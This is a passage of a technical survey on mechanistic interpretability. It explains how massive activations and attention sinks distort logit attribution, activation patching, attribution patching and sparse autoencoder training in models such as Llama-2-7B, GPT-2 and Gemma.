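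Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the near-constant normalized vectors in Llama-2-7B, but the behaviour of the lens is derived from those vectors, not measured directly. The problem matters most for maps made by applying the lens at every position, as Dotsinski and colleagues did. Their prompt has a full stop in the middle, which would be a spike token in Llama-2-7B. The full stop should not cause this problem in Llama-3-8B, where Oh and colleagues found massive activations at the BOS token but not at full stops.

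### What still distorts scores at the final token

Most circuit studies read the output at the prompt's last token, which usually has no massive activations. In that case the step-up and step-down blocks write ordinary values, so the cancellation problem does not arise. For example, Gao and Gao's scores for Qwen3-4B added up to the model's margin with a small error.

The final token is sometimes a spike token. A prompt for Llama-2-7B might end with its first full stop, and a short prompt for Mistral-7B might end with "of", which can be a spike token in that model. Including the BOS token makes this less likely in Mistral, because the massive activations tend to move to it. Checking the largest coordinate at the final position takes one line of code.

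Attention sinks affect the final token indirectly. A head that attends mostly to a sink writes a nearly constant vector, so part of its score is the same for every prompt. Let $p$ be the attention it pays to the sink, $c$ the score it would get by attending only to the sink, and $m$ the score it would get from the other tokens alone. Its score is then

$$p\,c+(1-p)\,m.$$

Suppose $c$ is −0.4 nats and the head's attention to the sink falls from 90% to 50%. Its score rises from −0.36 to −0.20 even if the tokens it now attends to contribute nothing. The head appears to have added evidence for the answer when it has only written less of the constant vector. The sum follows from how attention works, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the vector is nearly constant in Llama-2-7B, but the sizes here are invented. Real effects are probably smaller, because sink tokens in that model have unusually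 small value vectors.

Subtracting each head's average score on unrelated prompts removes the constant part, but that part may still affect the model's computation. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average residual stream of Microsoft's Phi-2, leaving out the first 16 positions. Almost every block adds a small vector in roughly the same direction. In the first half of the network, the sum of these vectors is only weakly aligned with any vocabulary token, so direct attribution would give it small scores. Yet removing the sum from the stream at layer 10 made about nine times as many feed-forward neurons fire strongly. The sum acts through later blocks, and direct attribution ignores such indirect effects.

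### A constant push toward common words

Some coordinates affect the output directly at ordinary tokens. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value over all passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, and none of the last layers contained massive activations.

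They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and had each model predict the next token. Results for five of the models are below.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
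| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Without the outlier dimensions, most models predicted a wider variety of tokens and fewer common ones. With only those 12 coordinates left, Llama-3-8B mostly predicted "in", a comma, an opening bracket or "and". Gemma-2-9B and OPT-13B hardly depended on their outlier dimensions, so using them to predict common tokens is widespread but not universal.

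Macocco and colleagues found that when Pythia-12B predicts a less common word, such as "States", its outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". The other dimensions have to outweigh this contribution. In Llama-3-8B, the outlier dimensions also favour common tokens in such contexts, and their large values seem to come from the last feed-forward block alone.

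Attribution would therefore give Llama's last feed-forward block a positive score for common words in almost any context. This contribution should mostly cancel when we compare two names of similar frequency, which may be one reason the name-completion task is so convenient. But if we compare "the" with a rare noun, it could be the largest term in the logit difference, even though it has nothing to do with the circuit under study.

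### The frozen scale

The outlier dimensions also affect the normalization divisor. If 12 of 4,096 coordinates were 12 times as large as the others, they would account for about 30% of the squared length of the final residual stream. Removing them would make every other coordinate about 19% larger after normalization. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed, so it does not include this effect.

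This effect can reverse the result of an ablation. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 nats to a margin of 3 nats, and the divisor is 2. If removing the head also lowers the divisor to 1.8, the margin becomes (6 − 0.4)/1.8, or 3.11 nats, and the model appears to do better without a helpful head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result in Pythia-160M, where zeroing a last-layer head sometimes raised the logit difference even though the head's direct effect was positive. It also confirms that changes in the final LayerNorm's divisor can make up for part of a removed head's effect.

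The evidence from Llama is more reassuring but comes from a different test. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, deleted one sentence at a time from yes/no reading questions. For Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, they split the change in the normalized final vector into a direct part and a part due to the changed divisor. With $h$ and $h'$ as the final streams before and after the deletion, $\Delta h=h-h'$, and $f$ as the divisor,

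$$\Delta z=\frac{\Delta h}{f(h)}+h'\,\frac{f(h')-f(h)}{f(h)\,f(h')}.$$

Chlenski and colleagues found that the second part had only a small effect on the answer. But deleting a sentence leaves every block in place, including those that write the outlier dimensions regardless of the text. They did not test removing one of those blocks, which would probably change the divisor more.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

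A more radical solution is to remove the changing divisor. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced it in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. Replacing every divisor at once damaged the model irreparably, so Heimersheim replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between, on about 500 million tokens in total. The first position and the end-of-text tokens needed a separate, larger constant because their residual streams vary much more across coordinates. Heimersheim removed these special cases one by one at the end. The best model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm.

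Baroni and colleagues, who include Heimersheim, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. They first replaced the normalizations before the feed-forward blocks, then those before the queries and keys, then those before the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. To keep training stable, they added a penalty on differences in scale between positions. It pulled every token, including the first, towards the average scale of ordinary tokens. These are the losses on held-out web text after fine-tuning with and without LayerNorm:

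| Model | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Removing LayerNorm hurts performance only slightly on ordinary text, but the resulting models are overconfident. On a broader dataset, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm rose to 130 because three texts contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

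In GPT-2 small, attribution scores differed from direct effects by an average of 49%. This gap grew to 58% after fine-tuning with LayerNorm and fell to exactly zero after fine-tuning without it. It had to be zero without LayerNorm, because attribution is exact whenever the divisor is constant. The 49% is more informative because it measures the error in an unmodified model, but the figure may be different in Llama.

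Removing LayerNorm also changed the first token's vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The penalty on scale differences encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. So the models without LayerNorm allow exact attribution, but they lack the unusually large first-token vector that analysts of Llama must handle.

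Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that small transformers can perform comparably without it.

The nearest test on a Llama-like design is much smaller. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters with RMSNorm and SwiGLU on children's stories, gradually replacing the normalizations with fixed scales (*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*). When they kept only the final normalization, the loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5%. Attribution would still not be exact, because the final normalization supplies the divisor.

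Removing the final normalization as well raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%, but the models needed an extra training term to keep the scale of the final residual stream steady. Without this term the logits grew rapidly, because once the correct token has the highest logit, a model can lower its loss just by scaling up the final residual stream. The final normalization normally prevents this.

Neither group tried a pretrained Llama model, where the first position would be harder to handle. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the divisor at a spike token is about a hundred times the divisor at an ordinary token, so no single constant suits both. Fine-tuning would have to shrink the massive activations while preserving the attention sinks that depend on them.

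## Moving activation patching from GPT-2 to Llama

Activation patching avoids the problem of the frozen divisor, because the model recomputes every normalization after the patch. The risk is that a patch moves a massive activation along with the information under study. At a spike token, the residual stream consists of a nearly constant spike $s$ and some ordinary content $c$. Copying the clean stream into the corrupted run therefore changes it by

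$$x_{\text{clean}}-x_{\text{corrupted}}=(s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}})+(c_{\text{clean}}-c_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

If both prompts have massive activations at the same positions, these activations differ little between the prompts, and the patch mainly tests the content. If a position has a massive activation in only one of the prompts, the difference in that activation can run into the thousands and far exceed the difference due to content.

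### When the spike drops out

Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so all activations before the first changed token are identical in the two runs. If both prompts start with a BOS token, the massive activation at that position is the same in both runs, and patching it changes nothing.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt pair that meets this condition. The clean prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the other prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley". Both start with a BOS token. The word "and" can be a spike token in some models, but here it comes before the changed name, so its state is the same in both runs.

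A spike token after the changed word has similar but not identical states in the two runs. The small differences in its largest values should not matter, since Sun and colleagues set those values to their means without harm. Normalization also shrinks the token's content to almost nothing, so patching the token in a middle layer should have little effect. This result would be correct, because later layers can hardly use the content there.

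### Ablations that remove or spread the constant

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* favors replacement values from other prompts over zeros, because zeros can put a model in states that ordinary text never produces. At a spike token in Llama, zeros also remove a constant that the model needs for almost everything. Zeroing the first token's residual stream can therefore ruin name completion even if that token has nothing to do with names. Zeroing the step-up block would cause the same problem, so the block would appear in nearly every circuit. Repeating the ablation on unrelated text shows whether the damage is general.

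The damage from zeroing a whole vector is harder to predict. Llama's blocks have no bias terms, so a first token set to zero stays at zero in all later layers, and its attention score with every query is 0. It can still receive attention when the other scores are negative, but it adds nothing to the output, so heads lose the constant vector they normally receive. This follows from the architecture, whereas the measured collapse comes from zeroing only the massive activations and keeping the rest of the vector.

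Mean ablation can cause the opposite problem by creating spikes. Suppose an analyst averages the residual stream of Llama-2-7B over all positions of 100-token texts in which only the first token has a spike. The average is then about 26 and −15 in the two spike dimensions. If its other coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4, normalization turns those values into 42 and −25, not far from the 55 and −32 of a real spike token. Replacing an ordinary token's residual stream with this average could turn the token into an attention sink. Averaging each position separately, or leaving out spike tokens, avoids the problem.

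### Spikes at different positions

Changing a single word can move a spike. Suppose an analyst is studying how Mistral-7B chooses between "are" and "is". The clean prompt is "The mayor and the city", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt is "The mayor near the city", which calls for "is". The analyst leaves out the BOS token and copies the middle-layer residual stream at "and" into the position of "near".

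In Mistral-7B, "and" can be a spike token. If it is one here, the patch also creates a new attention sink. Suppose a later head gave 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the others. Adding a second sink with the same score would leave each sink with 47% and the other tokens with about 5% between them. The head would then take in about half as much from ordinary tokens, which could change the choice of verb even if the patch carried no information about grammatical number.

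This example is an inference from where spikes occur and how softmax works, not a reported experiment. A better corrupted prompt might be "The mayor of the city", because "of" can also be a spike token in Mistral-7B. The analyst would still have to check that both words produce spikes in these prompts. Adding a BOS token would make a spike at either word less likely.

Published prompts contain similar mismatches. For example, Kramár and colleagues tested a pair of unrelated text fragments in which "and" lines up with "rules". They used Pythia models with a BOS token, so the mismatch may have done no harm, but the same pair could give misleading results in another model.

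Extra punctuation, or prompts of different lengths, can also align a spike in one prompt with an ordinary token in the other. An extra BOS token can add a spike. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token. The BOS token was still an attention sink in its new position, and so was the token now in first position. In Llama-2-7B, the sink score of the first position fell only from 0.932 to 0.918. An analyst who tokenizes a fragment separately and pastes it into a prompt should therefore check that the tokenizer has not added a second BOS token.

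### When a repeated word looks like a first token

A language model asked to repeat one word many times may drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this failure to the mechanism that creates the first token's massive activation.

In Llama-2-7B, the first attention layer separates first tokens from all others. Its heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one, but at the first token they can only pass on its own value vector $v$. A long run of one word has nearly the same result. All copies have the same value vector in this layer, and the weights $p_i$ add up to one, so

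$$\sum_i p_i v_i=v\sum_i p_i=v.$$

Earlier words still contribute a little, but their share shrinks as the run of repeated words gets longer. The model then treats the repeated words like first tokens and gives them spikes, and they become attention sinks.

Yona and colleagues needed about 450 repetitions to produce this effect in Llama-1-7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The neurons responsible were the ones other groups had found to write the massive activations. Zeroing these neurons reduced the norm of the residual stream at both the BOS token and the repeated words.

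To fix the problem in Llama-2-7B, Yona and colleagues set one of these neurons, 7890, to its second-token value at every position after the first. Accuracy on five benchmarks changed by −0.18 to +0.97 percentage points. Similar edits lowered Llama-1's score on one benchmark by 1.83 points and Mistral's scores on all five by 0.48 to 1.11 points. They call the changes negligible, which is fair for Llama-2 but less clearly fair for Mistral.

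The edit should also weaken the spike at Llama-2-7B's first full stop, because that token activates the same neurons. If so, the small change in accuracy suggests the model does not need this second spike as long as the first token keeps its own. Yona and colleagues did not test this directly.

Most prompts in circuit studies are far too short for exact repetition to matter, but two different words can have a similar effect if the same first-layer head handles both. For example, the two-token prompt "Sch Com" produced unusually long vectors at both positions in Llama-2. However, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not produce sinks in that model.

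### Prompts without a BOS token

If a prompt has no BOS token, its first word usually becomes a spike token, and later blocks get little information about which word it is.

Suppose an analyst compares "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of" in Llama-2-7B. Patching the first word before the step-up block in layer 2 transfers the city's identity. After that block, the patch mostly replaces one spike with an almost identical one, so its effect should drop sharply. The analyst might conclude that the model has finished processing the subject by layer 2. Even if that is true for this prompt, it could be false when the same word appears in the middle of a sentence, where it has no spike.

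TransformerLens, a library that many circuit researchers use, guards against this by adding a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one. According to the notes in its *HookedTransformer.py*, it does so because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. Its patching tutorial for GPT-2 also explains that the first token is "treated weirdly" and that the extra token often makes the model's behaviour more stable. Peng and colleagues point out that models without a BOS token also form a sink at the first position. In those models, an analyst can start both prompts with the same neutral token.

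The clearest evidence that a missing BOS token matters comes from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a stored fact by altering one matrix in a feed-forward block. Its developers used activation patching to choose the layer. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a single ROME edit could ruin each of three language models, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) identified the cause.

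ROME represents the subject of a fact by a vector inside the feed-forward block, which it calls a key. (This has nothing to do with attention keys.) The standard code computed two versions. One, $\bar k$, was an average over prompts with random text in front of the subject. The other, $k^u$, came from the prompt without added text. The update to the matrix had the denominator

$$(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u,$$

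where $C$ is a fixed matrix computed from many keys. When a one-word subject opened the prompt, $k^u$ was the key of a first token, which is very different from the key of the same word later in a text. The denominator became tiny and the edit enormous.

| Measure | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average denominator, normal edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, edits that ruin the model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
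| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Highest perplexity after a ruinous edit | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Highest perplexity for the same edits with $\bar k$ throughout | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently found the inconsistency and released corrected code.

Edits to one-word subjects at the start of the prompt caused nearly all the collapses in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The same edits did not cause collapse in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, whose tokenizers add a BOS token, but all three models collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed that token.

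Llama-2-7B also had 21 failures of its own among 21,919 facts, and in all of them the subject ended in a full stop. Yang and colleagues did not explain these failures, but the location of the model's massive activations may explain them. Only the first full stop in a text is a spike token in Llama-2-7B, so a subject's full stop would carry a spike in the bare prompt but not after random text that already contains a full stop. The 21 edits did little harm to the other models, which is consistent with this explanation because GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B have no massive activations at full stops, and in Mistral-7B they tend to appear at the BOS token instead.

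Using $\bar k$ throughout prevented the collapse, but the edits that had caused it now mostly failed when the subject came first in the test prompt. In GPT-2 XL, only 5.19% of these edits worked in that position, compared with 100% when random text preceded the subject. The corrected edits changed how the model processed the subject later in a text but barely changed its behaviour at the first position. For the same reason, a patching result may not transfer between the first position and later ones.

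### Distances that mostly measure the spike

Researchers sometimes compare patched states by distance or cosine similarity, but a few coordinates can determine the result, as with the rogue dimensions described in 2021. In Llama-2-7B, two spike tokens have a cosine similarity close to 1 whatever their content, while the similarity between a spike token and an ordinary token is near 0.

Euclidean distance is no better. The two largest values at a spike token have standard deviations of 141 and 83 between texts. Suppose two such tokens have unrelated content with a root mean square of 0.4 per coordinate. If the variation is independent between texts, the expected squared distance is

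$$2(141^2+83^2)+2\cdot4094\cdot0.4^2\approx 53{,}500+1{,}300.$$

Small fluctuations in the spike account for about 98% of this. Removing the spike dimensions from both vectors before comparing them solves the problem.

Cosine similarity with the BOS token is still useful for finding displaced spikes. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) studied a speech recognizer built on Llama, where some mid-sequence tokens were sinks. From layer 2 onwards, the states of these tokens were closely aligned with the BOS token's state. Rotating two of these states away from the BOS state removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's state towards it created both.

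### Checks before patching

The most useful check is to print the values in the spike dimensions at every position of both prompts. Patching already requires both runs, so this adds almost no compute. Adding a BOS token takes up one position.

Matching the prompts is more restrictive. They should have the same length, with delimiters and function words in the same places, which rules out many natural comparisons. Punctuation itself is also hard to study this way, since changing a full stop may move the spike.

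Patching the output of a single head or feed-forward block carries less risk than patching the whole stream, because blocks in the middle layers write little to the spike dimensions, but it takes many more runs. For a 13-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, patching the whole stream at every layer and position takes 416 runs, while patching every head at every position takes 13,312. Patching every head at every position in GPT-2 small takes 1,872.

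### Gradient shortcuts

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $M$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference, $a$ a component's value and $a'$ its replacement. The estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot(a'-a).$$

The estimate assumes that the output responds to the change in a straight line. Kramár and colleagues found that this often fails for the queries and keys of attention heads, because softmax is nearly flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1. If a token has attention weight $\alpha$ and its score rises by $t$, the actual and estimated weights are

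$$\alpha_{\text{actual}}=\frac{\alpha e^t}{1-\alpha+\alpha e^t},\qquad \alpha_{\text{estimated}}=\alpha+\alpha(1-\alpha)t.$$

With $\alpha=0.01$ and $t=5$, the actual weight is 60%, but the estimate is 6%. Llama should be prone to this error because attention sinks leave little attention for other tokens, which makes weights as small as 0.01 common.

Kramár and colleagues fixed it by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it recovered many important queries and keys that the basic method had ranked far too low. They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancelled their effect through later blocks, so a small error in either part hid a large total effect. Their fix for this needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

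Saturated attention may matter less when patching the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that such patches kept 90% of their effect with attention weights held fixed. It also notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 1%. Ordinary patches may not raise scores that much.

Normalization is another possible source of error. In a toy model that only divides a vector by its length, Kramár and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with one that holds the divisor fixed. Holding it fixed was more accurate when the old and new vectors had similar lengths but very different directions, and often less accurate when the vectors were close together.

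Neither version can handle a displaced spike. In Llama-2-7B, a spike token's vector is over 100 times as long as an ordinary one. Applying the toy model to vectors of these lengths at right angles to each other gives the following results:

- When a spike replaces an ordinary state, both versions overestimate the new normalized vector by a factor of more than 100.
- When an ordinary state replaces a spike, the ordinary gradient predicts almost no change, although the normalized vector actually turns by 90 degrees. With a fixed divisor, the predicted vector almost vanishes.

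For well-matched prompts, normalization seems to matter much less. Baroni and colleagues applied attribution patching to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with and without LayerNorm, on 480 name-completion prompts. They expected removing LayerNorm to make the estimates more accurate, but the average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). All prompts had the same length and the names in the same positions, so the experiment did not test displaced spikes.

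Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide a direct comparison between GPT-2 and Llama. They used the second derivatives $H$ of the output measure to estimate how far its response departs from a straight line, and corrected the estimate to

$$\hat\Delta+\tfrac12(a'-a)^\top H(a'-a).$$

For larger patches, they split the change into five steps and corrected each step. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. In the year task, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year.

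| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

Attribution patching was about as accurate in Llama as in GPT-2 on the name task, and more accurate on the year task. Massive activations therefore do not make the method generally unreliable in Llama. The errors on factual recall remained large even after correction. In the factual recall and year tasks, Zhang and Wang replaced the third token with a random one. The random token could sometimes be a delimiter, but they did not check whether the replacement moved any spikes.

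The one-step correction needs two backward passes per head and prompt, and the five-step version needs ten. To save time, an analyst can apply the correction only where it is large relative to the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, the ratio of correction to estimate exceeded 0.3 for 40% of components, and correcting those caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. The analyst can then patch the highest-ranked components exactly. If only one of the prompts has a spike at some position, it is better to rewrite the prompts, because exact patching would accurately measure the spike's effect but not answer the question about the circuit.

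## 2024 to 2026: how builders of sparse autoencoders handled the first token

An analyst who suspects that a spike has distorted a patching result can change the prompt, but cannot change which activations a finished sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained on or how its builder scaled them. Most researchers download finished SAEs because training a full set takes a lot of compute. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute to build the *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The builders of the main public sets reduced the first token's influence in different ways, before anyone had measured how much massive activations distort SAEs.

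### One loss for two very different tokens

Long vectors count for more in an SAE's squared error. Suppose a spike token's vector has length 3,000 and an ordinary token's has length 30, roughly as in Llama-2-7B. If the SAE's error is 1% of the first vector's length and 50% of the second's, the errors have lengths 30 and 15. The table shows how each method of preparing the data changes the loss from these relative errors.

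| Preparation | Loss from spike token | Loss from ordinary token | Spike token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 225 | 80% |
| Divide both vectors by 2,121 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 80% |
| Scale each vector to length 1 | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.04% |
| Leave out the spike token | none | 225 | 0% |

Without preprocessing, the SAE reduces its loss more by correcting the last 1% of the spike than by learning the missing half of the ordinary token. Longer texts reduce the problem, but in a text of 1,024 tokens with one spike token, that token would still account for 91% of the total squared length.

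Dividing all vectors by the same number leaves the balance between tokens unchanged, but it changes the balance between error and sparsity. Gemma Scope's loss adds a fixed charge $\lambda$ for every active feature:

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_0,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active features. A feature is worth using only if it lowers the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If a builder scales the 1,024-token text to an average squared length of 1, each ordinary token ends up with only 0.09. With the spike token left out, each would have 1. For the same $\lambda$, including the spike therefore makes it about 11 times harder for a feature to pay for itself at ordinary tokens.

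### OpenAI's normalization of each token

For their GPT-2 small and GPT-4 SAEs, Gao and colleagues subtracted from each activation vector the mean of its coordinates, then scaled the result to length 1. They argue that this matches how the model uses the residual stream, since its blocks take a normalized copy as input. It also gives all tokens equal weight, and they believe one of its main effects is making the first token less important.

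In GPT-2 small, the first token's vector is more than ten times as long as the others, except in the early layers and the last one. OpenAI's training texts were each 64 tokens long. If first-token vectors were exactly ten times as long as the others, they would have made up 61% of the total squared length without normalization, instead of 1.6% with it.

Gao and colleagues found that the first position was especially easy for the SAE to reconstruct relative to the size of its activations. Yet replacing the residual stream with the reconstruction harmed the model's prediction at that position more than its predictions elsewhere. They suggest that the model uses the large values to process other tokens, and may subtract them near the end of the network to make the first position's own prediction.

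The lengths in the table show why that would cause trouble. A 1% error in a vector of length 3,000 has length 30, as long as an ordinary vector. The error has little effect in the middle layers, because normalization shrinks it along with the spike. But it stays in the stream after the model removes the spike, and can then obscure the token's remaining content.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) also normalizes each token separately, because it trains a single SAE on activations from many layers. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and stores both numbers to restore the original scale later. It then divides each token's loss by the squared length of the normalized vector. This changes almost nothing, because the normalized vectors already have nearly the same length.

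### Leaving out special tokens

Lieberum and colleagues excluded start, end and padding tokens when they collected activations, then scaled all the vectors by the same number. They do not explain the exclusion for their main set of autoencoders. For a smaller set trained on a chat version of Gemma 2, they said they left out the fixed text that opens the user's turn because its tokens have much larger vectors and are the same in every document.

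He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 SAEs and related models on Llama-3.1-8B. They placed a BOS token before every document but excluded the activations of the start and end tokens from training, also without giving a reason. They say they then scaled each input to a length of $\sqrt d$, or 64, but in their formula all inputs are scaled by the same factor, based on the average length.

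There is a good case for excluding the BOS token. When it comes first, it can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text. An analyst can store that vector and does not need an SAE to describe it.

The argument is weaker when the first token is an ordinary word, because that word varies between inputs. After the step-up block, however, the spike hides most of the information about which word it is, so running Llama-2-7B on the single word "Paris" is a poor way to learn how the model represents the city. Putting a BOS token before the word gives a more typical activation. The activation for "Paris" in an ordinary sentence might be closer to that of an unrelated word in second position than to that of "Paris" alone.

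An SAE trained without the BOS vector may reconstruct it badly, which could disrupt the attention sink and hurt predictions throughout the text when the SAE's output replaces the model's activations. Keeping the original vector at the BOS position avoids this problem. Lieberum and colleagues left special tokens out of their evaluation averages, so their scores do not measure how the SAEs perform on those tokens.

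The explained variance formula in He and colleagues has a related weakness. It divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean, so a constant vector present at every token would raise the score even if the SAE learned only that vector.

Exclusion by token type works well for Llama-3.1-8B, whose massive activations are almost all at the first position. It is less reliable for Gemma 3 because leaving out special tokens cannot remove massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished", which Owen and colleagues found in two of the models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five Gemma 3 models and largely kept the earlier training method, including the single scale. Spikes at ordinary words may partly explain why Delisle and Tan found that these SAEs' overall error scores understate the error outside PC1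 by about half.

### Filtering by length

In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) filtered out activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. These activations were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Filtering by norm can catch spikes at any token, which matters for models such as Qwen2.5-7B, where spikes also occur at later positions.

The Qwen Team do not state the cutoff, so users cannot tell which tokens an SAE was trained on. Those tokens may also differ between layers. The set covers all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, where massive activations appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers. A length filter could keep the first token in layers 1–6 and remove it in most later layers. An analyst following a first-token feature through the network might then see it disappear at layer 7 because the training data changed, even if the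 model still carried the information.

### Features that are active much of the time

Reducing the weight of the first token does not stop an SAE from learning features for it. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active features in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The third most frequent was always a first-token feature. Its value at the first token was usually between 14.6 and 14.8, but it also had smaller values at later tokens and was active at about 30% of all tokens. They found no interpretable pattern in the smaller values and suspected interference between the first-token direction and other content.

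This feature always seemed to come with a second feature that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues guessed that such pairs were a training failure, in which the second feature cancels the first one's stray activity.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title. According to Delisle and Tan, it identified pairs of frequently active features in Gemma Scope that point in opposite directions along PC1. A simple explanation is that SAE feature activations cannot be negative, so if the model's activations vary on both sides of the SAE's constant bias along one direction, the SAE can use one feature for each side. For example, one feature can add 3 along PC1 at one token, while its partner subtracts 2 at another. Both features are useful, but they describe one direction rather than two separate concepts.

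Gemma Scope's SAEs never trained on the BOS token, so they must have learned these pairs from other tokens. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-2-2B and 9B only when they included the BOS token. The pairs therefore probably reflect something that varies across ordinary text, and a single direction may still dominate even when builders exclude the first token.

In their SAEs for Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues penalized features that were active too often. The stronger setting of the penalty eliminated every feature active at more than 10% of tokens. If the model uses a direction at every token, the SAE then needs at least ten features to cover it, or must leave part of it in the bias or the reconstruction error. A circuit diagram could therefore show one common direction as if it were many separate parts.

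### Special tokens in chat models

Chat models use extra markers to show who is speaking, and these markers are often important to the models' behaviour. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs for such models should train on whole conversations. The usual method joins unrelated documents and cuts them into blocks of equal length, so tokens can attend to text from a different document. Their alternative, FAST, processes each conversation separately.

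FAST, which keeps conversations separate during training, was tested on seven Llama and Qwen chat models. For one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B, the average squared error at special tokens was 36.7 after training on blocks of general text, 2.8 after training on blocks of conversations and 1.6 with FAST. Most of the improvement came from using conversations, where the special tokens occur, and a smaller part from keeping the conversations separate.

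Special tokens remained harder to reconstruct than other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, their error was about 20 times the all-token average for autoencoders trained on blocks of conversations and about 5 times for those trained with FAST. These are absolute errors, so longer activation vectors could account for some of the gap.

Li and colleagues then strengthened features linked to special tokens while the models answered 1,010 instructions. They added a feature's direction to the stream at strengths from 15 to 200. Strengths of 15 to 50 made answers more relevant and engaging, while strengths above 100 made them repetitive.

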